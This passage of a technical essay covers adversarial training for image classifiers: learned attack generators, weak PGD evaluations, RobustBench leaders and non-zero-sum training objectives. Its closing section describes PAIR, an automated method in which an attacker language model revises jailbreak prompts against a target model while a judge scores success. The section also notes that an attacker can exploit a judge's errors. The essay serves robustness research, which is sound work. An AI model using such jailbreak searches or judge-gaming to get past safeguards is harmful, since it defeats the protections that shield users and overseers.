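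The earlier two-point example shows why this could be a problem. The point (0.1, 0.05) has label +1, and a good classifier has weights (1, 1). Suppose the stand-in's weights are (1, 1) or (−1, −1) with equal probability. A perturbation that lowers the margin under one draw raises it by the same amount under the other. The mean logistic loss over both draws is 0.696 without a perturbation, 0.693 with (−0.1, −0.1) and 0.708 with (0.1, 0.1). A generator trained to maximize this mean therefore learns to output (0.1, 0.1), which makes the point easier for the good classifier to label correctly.

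Real convolutional networks are less symmetrical than this. Even with random weights, they may respond to edges and contrast in some of the same ways as trained networks, and the generator is trained on only ten draws of those weights, one after another. It could still learn something useful, but the evidence for that has to come from the experiments, since the training objective gives little reason to expect it.

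### What is lost when the attacker stops adapting

Write φ₀ for the generator's frozen weights. In the notation used above for the shared loss,

J(θ, φ₀) ≤ max over φ of J(θ, φ) ≤ mean over i of [ max over δ of L(f(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ) ]

The amortization gap is the difference between the second and third quantities. Freezing the generator adds the difference between the first and second. The classifier trains to lower J(θ, φ₀), and no attacker update raises it again. In the two-point example, training would settle permanently at the constant that cancels the frozen perturbation.

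Freezing also removes a safeguard against label leaking, because a frozen generator can't change a pattern that the classifier has learned to recognize.

Freezing the generator also has benefits. The two networks can't cycle through the same strategies when one of them is fixed, and the classifier can't overpower the generator while the generator is training. Ensemble adversarial training has the same advantages, but Wang and Yu's version gave little robustness against PGD.

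### How much the generator adds

The UAA paper reports much better results than that. On CIFAR-10, a WRN-34-10 trained with UAA, random erasing and AugMix had 92.29% clean accuracy and 48.83% accuracy under PGD. The best of ten other augmentation methods had 13.73% accuracy under PGD.

This comparison flatters UAA because it includes two other augmentations and *soft labels*, which move a little of each label's weight to the wrong classes. Soft labels alone have a large effect. They raised the accuracy of a classifier trained with RandAugment, a set of random image edits, from 6.37% to 43.48% under FGSM. A second comparison by Wang and colleagues is fairer. Judging by the matching figures, all its rows use soft labels:

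| Other augmentation | FGSM, without UAA | FGSM, with UAA | PGD, without UAA | PGD, with UAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.67% | 39.93% | – | 25.06% |
| Random erasing | 41.56% | 44.76% | 19.18% | 27.51% |
| RandAugment | 43.48% | 46.93% | 22.11% | 33.61% |
| Random erasing and AugMix | 46.93% | 54.62% | 33.58% | 51.17% |
| RandAugment and AugMix | 47.16% | 49.55% | 30.52% | 47.44% |

The generator adds between 8 and 18 points under PGD. (The 51.17% seems to belong to the same classifier as the 48.83%, since the other three accuracies are identical, but Wang and colleagues don't explain the difference.) They don't compare the generator with random noise of the same size. Gaussian noise had accounted for most of the benefit of learned noise on ImageNet-C, and it might do so here.

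Two of their findings suggest that the benefit doesn't come from the strength of the attack. Training the generator for more than ten epochs could make the final classifier less robust, and raising the generator's ε from 0.03 to 0.05 lowered accuracy under PGD from 48.83% to 41.95%.

### Doubts about the PGD figures

Wang and colleagues report no AutoAttack result, and their PGD attack seems weak. PGD should reduce accuracy at least as much as FGSM at the same ε, but on CIFAR-100 the UAA-trained classifier had 30.46% accuracy under PGD and 19.5% under FGSM.

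Athalye and colleagues list a one-step attack beating a longer one as a warning sign of gradient masking. Here a flaw in the attack is a more likely explanation, because the same thing happened with classifiers that would not be expected to mask their gradients. The undefended CIFAR-100 classifier had 5.98% accuracy under PGD and 2.81% under FGSM. The classifier trained with PGD on CIFAR-10 had 68.00% under PGD and 48.95% under FGSM. Wang and colleagues attribute the 68.00% to testing with the same attack used in training, but Mądry and colleagues also used PGD for both, and their classifier's accuracy was about ten points lower under PGD than under FGSM. An undefended ResNet-18 kept 20.93% accuracy under PGD, which usually reduces such a network's accuracy to almost zero. Steps that were too small, or a smaller ε for PGD than for FGSM, would explain all of these results.

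UAA's soft labels are another reason for caution, because adversarial interpolation also used them and lost much of its apparent robustness under AutoAttack. I would not treat UAA's 48.83% as comparable to PGD figures from better-tested defences.

 

### Cost, and a cheaper way to train

While the classifier trains, UAA needs only one forward pass through the generator and no attack gradients. On a single graphics card, PGD training took 10 hours 43 minutes, compared with 6 hours 59 minutes for UAA with random erasing and AugMix, and 2 hours 2 minutes for UAA with RandAugment. Both UAA versions use the same generator, so the other augmentations must account for most of the five-hour difference between them. The faster version is less robust, with 33.61% accuracy under PGD.

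One-step gradient attacks offer similar savings and have passed harder tests. Lin compares several with ten-step PGD training under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100, at the smallest of four perturbation sizes, N-FGSM, which adds random noise before the FGSM step, had 22.68% accuracy. Adding Lin's method for suppressing abnormal adversarial examples raised this to 22.93%, compared with 23.78% for PGD training. At the largest size, N-FGSM fell to 0.00%, while Lin's version had 3.46% and PGD training 4.13%. So by the end of 2025, training with a single gradient step and no second network could come within one percentage point of PGD training under AutoAttack.

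### The most robust classifiers

RobustBench ranks classifiers by their lowest accuracy under any known attack. In April 2026, its CIFAR-10 list for ε = 8/255 had 98 defended models. The leader, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), had 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy.

Second place went to the same kind of network with MeanSparse added, which suppresses small variations in the features of an already trained classifier. MeanSparse raised accuracy under AutoAttack to 75.28%, but an adaptive attack lowered it to 73.10%, slightly less than the network had without MeanSparse. The adaptive attack used a smooth approximation in the backward pass, the technique that had revealed the weakness of thermometer encoding in 2018. On another leading classifier, MeanSparse raised AutoAttack accuracy from 71.07% to 72.08%, and the adaptive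 attack lowered it to 68.94%.

A MeanSparse model also leads on ImageNet. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that it has 62.12% accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 4/255 and 78.80% on clean images. Bunzel measures robustness only with AutoAttack, so the 62.12% may be a few points too high.

The leaderboard is also out of date, as the newest RobustBench model in Bunzel's July 2026 comparison dates from 2024. It may be incomplete too. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports beating the previous ImageNet record by 11.4 points with ViT-g, a very large vision transformer trained on the web-scale DataComp-1B dataset. If that record was the 59.56% that led the leaderboard in mid-2024, the new figure would be about 71%, well above the top score in Bunzel's list.

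### Where the gains came from

RobustBench's notes on its ten leading CIFAR-10 entries don't mention a learned attacker. The highest-ranked method with one is LAS-AT, in 43rd place. Each of the ten either trains on 20 to 300 million synthetic images or builds on a classifier that was trained this way. CIFAR-10 itself has 50,000 training images.

Several entries use the same WRN-70-16 network, which makes a rough comparison possible:

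| Network | Extra training images | Best known robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| WRN-70-16 | None | 57.14% |
| WRN-70-16 with LAS-AT | None | 57.61% |
| WRN-70-16 | 1 million synthetic | 64.20% |
| WRN-70-16 | Real images | 65.87% |
| WRN-70-16 | 100 million synthetic | 66.10% |
| WRN-70-16 | 50 million synthetic, from a better image generator | 70.69% |
| WRN-94-16 | 300 million synthetic | 73.71% |

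The rows with no extra images and with real extra images come from the same 2020 work, so the 8.7-point gain between them is the cleanest estimate of how much extra images can add. LAS-AT's learned strategy adds half a point. The other rows also differ in their training recipes, but image quality seems to matter as well as quantity, since 50 million better images helped more than 100 million older ones.

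With the same 100 million synthetic images, robust accuracy also rose with network size, from 58.50% for a small residual network to 63.38% for WRN-28-10 and 66.10% for WRN-70-16. The last step up in the table changes both size and data, so the table doesn't show how much of the three-point gain came from each. The leaderboard doesn't list training compute either, so the effect of extra computation can't be separated from the effects of size and data.

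The current leader is far more robust than Wang and Yu's generator-trained classifiers and also more accurate on clean images, so clean accuracy is no longer one of the better arguments for generators. The leader is still less accurate on clean images than the best ordinary classifier in Bunzel's comparison, which reaches 99.50%.

More data and larger networks may not be enough to close the remaining gap. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes earlier CIFAR-10 work in which robustness grew with data and network size but levelled off near 90%, partly because some perturbed images also fool people. If a perturbation makes a cat look like a dog to a person, it makes little sense to count the answer "dog" as an error.

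Reducing the computation in the inner loop matters more at larger scale. One pass through 300 million images with ten-step PGD would take three billion attack gradients, compared with 500,000 for CIFAR-10. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* also identifies the computation for these repeated attacks as the obstacle to larger training runs. A learned attacker that halved the time would save far more at this scale than in the small experiments where researchers have tested the idea.

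### Should the attacker maximize the classifier's loss?

Most of the learned attackers described so far train to raise the same loss that the classifier trains to lower. This makes adversarial training a *zero-sum game*, in which one side gains what the other loses. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that this is a mistake, because the attacker is meant to cause errors and the loss is only a stand-in for them.

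Cross-entropy loss works as a stand-in for classification error when training the classifier. If the classifier gives a wrong answer, the correct class has a probability of at most one half, so the loss is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. Pushing the loss below that value therefore removes the error. But a high loss doesn't guarantee a wrong answer, so the attacker can raise the loss without causing an error.

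Suppose there are three classes and two permitted perturbations:

| Perturbation | Correct class | Second class | Third class | Loss | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.08 | Right |
| B | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.71 | Wrong |

An attacker that maximizes the loss chooses A and misses the error at B. This can't happen with two classes, where a loss above ln 2 always means an error. With ten classes, a loss between ln 2 (0.69) and ln 10 (2.30) can come from either a right or a wrong answer.

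Replacing errors with a loss still leaves some guarantee of robustness. If the exact maximum of the loss for an image is below ln 2, the correct class keeps more than half the probability under every permitted perturbation, so the classifier cannot make an error. Robey and colleagues therefore go a little too far when they conclude that the replacement voids all such guarantees. Above ln 2, the guarantee no longer holds, and even a perfect search for the highest loss may return an image that the classifier gets right.

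Their remedy gives the two sides different objectives. The attacker looks for the perturbation that lifts some wrong class furthest above the correct one:

δ\* = the δ in the ε-ball that maximizes [ max over j ≠ y of ( f_j(x + δ) − f_y(x + δ) ) ]

Here f_j is the classifier's score for class j. The classifier then trains to lower its ordinary loss at x + δ\*. In the example, the attacker now chooses B.

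AutoAttack's targeted search on score differences follows similar reasoning and was the attack that exposed weaknesses in feature scattering and adversarial interpolation. Robey and colleagues report that their attack matches, and sometimes beats, the strongest existing ones. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) compares a version with 30 steps and one start against AutoAttack with 100 steps and five restarts.

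Training with it gave about the same robustness as standard adversarial training but removed *robust overfitting*, in which robust accuracy on test images falls late in training while accuracy on the training images keeps rising. Standard adversarial training has to stop at the right moment to avoid this.

The drawback is that each wrong class needs a separate search. With ten classes and ten steps, this takes 90 attack gradients per image instead of ten, and with ImageNet's thousand classes it would take nearly 10,000. A network that takes the target class as an extra input could share this work across classes, much as Baluja and Fischer trained one generator per target.

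By this argument, a learned generator can raise the shared loss J by making the classifier unsure about images it still gets right. The generator may then look strong during training while finding few errors. Lee and colleagues' generator has the same weakness, although its loss is the probability of the correct class, because A lowers that probability more than B does.

The results of Baytaş and Deb's feature-based generator show that using a different loss is not enough by itself. The attacker's objective has to track errors more closely than cross-entropy does.

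Danskin's theorem does not apply when the attacker has a separate objective, because δ\* then maximizes something other than the classifier's loss. A change in θ can then also change the loss by moving δ\*, and the usual training step ignores this effect. Ignoring it causes no error where δ\* is in a corner of the ε-ball and stays there after a small change in θ.

### An attacking and a defending language model

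When the target is a language model, the attacker can be one too. Robey's thesis describes PAIR, an automated search for *jailbreaks*, which are prompts that get a model to produce content it should refuse. The attacker writes a prompt, the target answers, and a judge decides whether the attempt succeeded. The attacker then revises its prompt. In one experiment, PAIR ran 30 conversations for each request, with up to three rounds in each. Finding a successful jailbreak took 34 seconds on average and cost about three cents.

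PAIR is closer to PGD than to a learned attacker. The attacker is an off-the-shelf language model, such as Mixtral, whose weights don't change. It adapts only within a conversation, and its search starts over for each request, as PGD's does for each image. The target's weights don't change either, so neither model can collapse or cycle as jointly trained networks can.

The choice of objective also matters here, because the judge that determines whether an attack succeeded can be wrong. Robey therefore compared six judges with the majority vote of three human experts on 100 prompts and responses. An attacker trained on a judge's verdicts could learn to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of the target's, just as an image attacker can raise the loss without causing errors.

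*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* notes that larger language models are not consistently more robust, in contrast to the steady gains on CIFAR-10.
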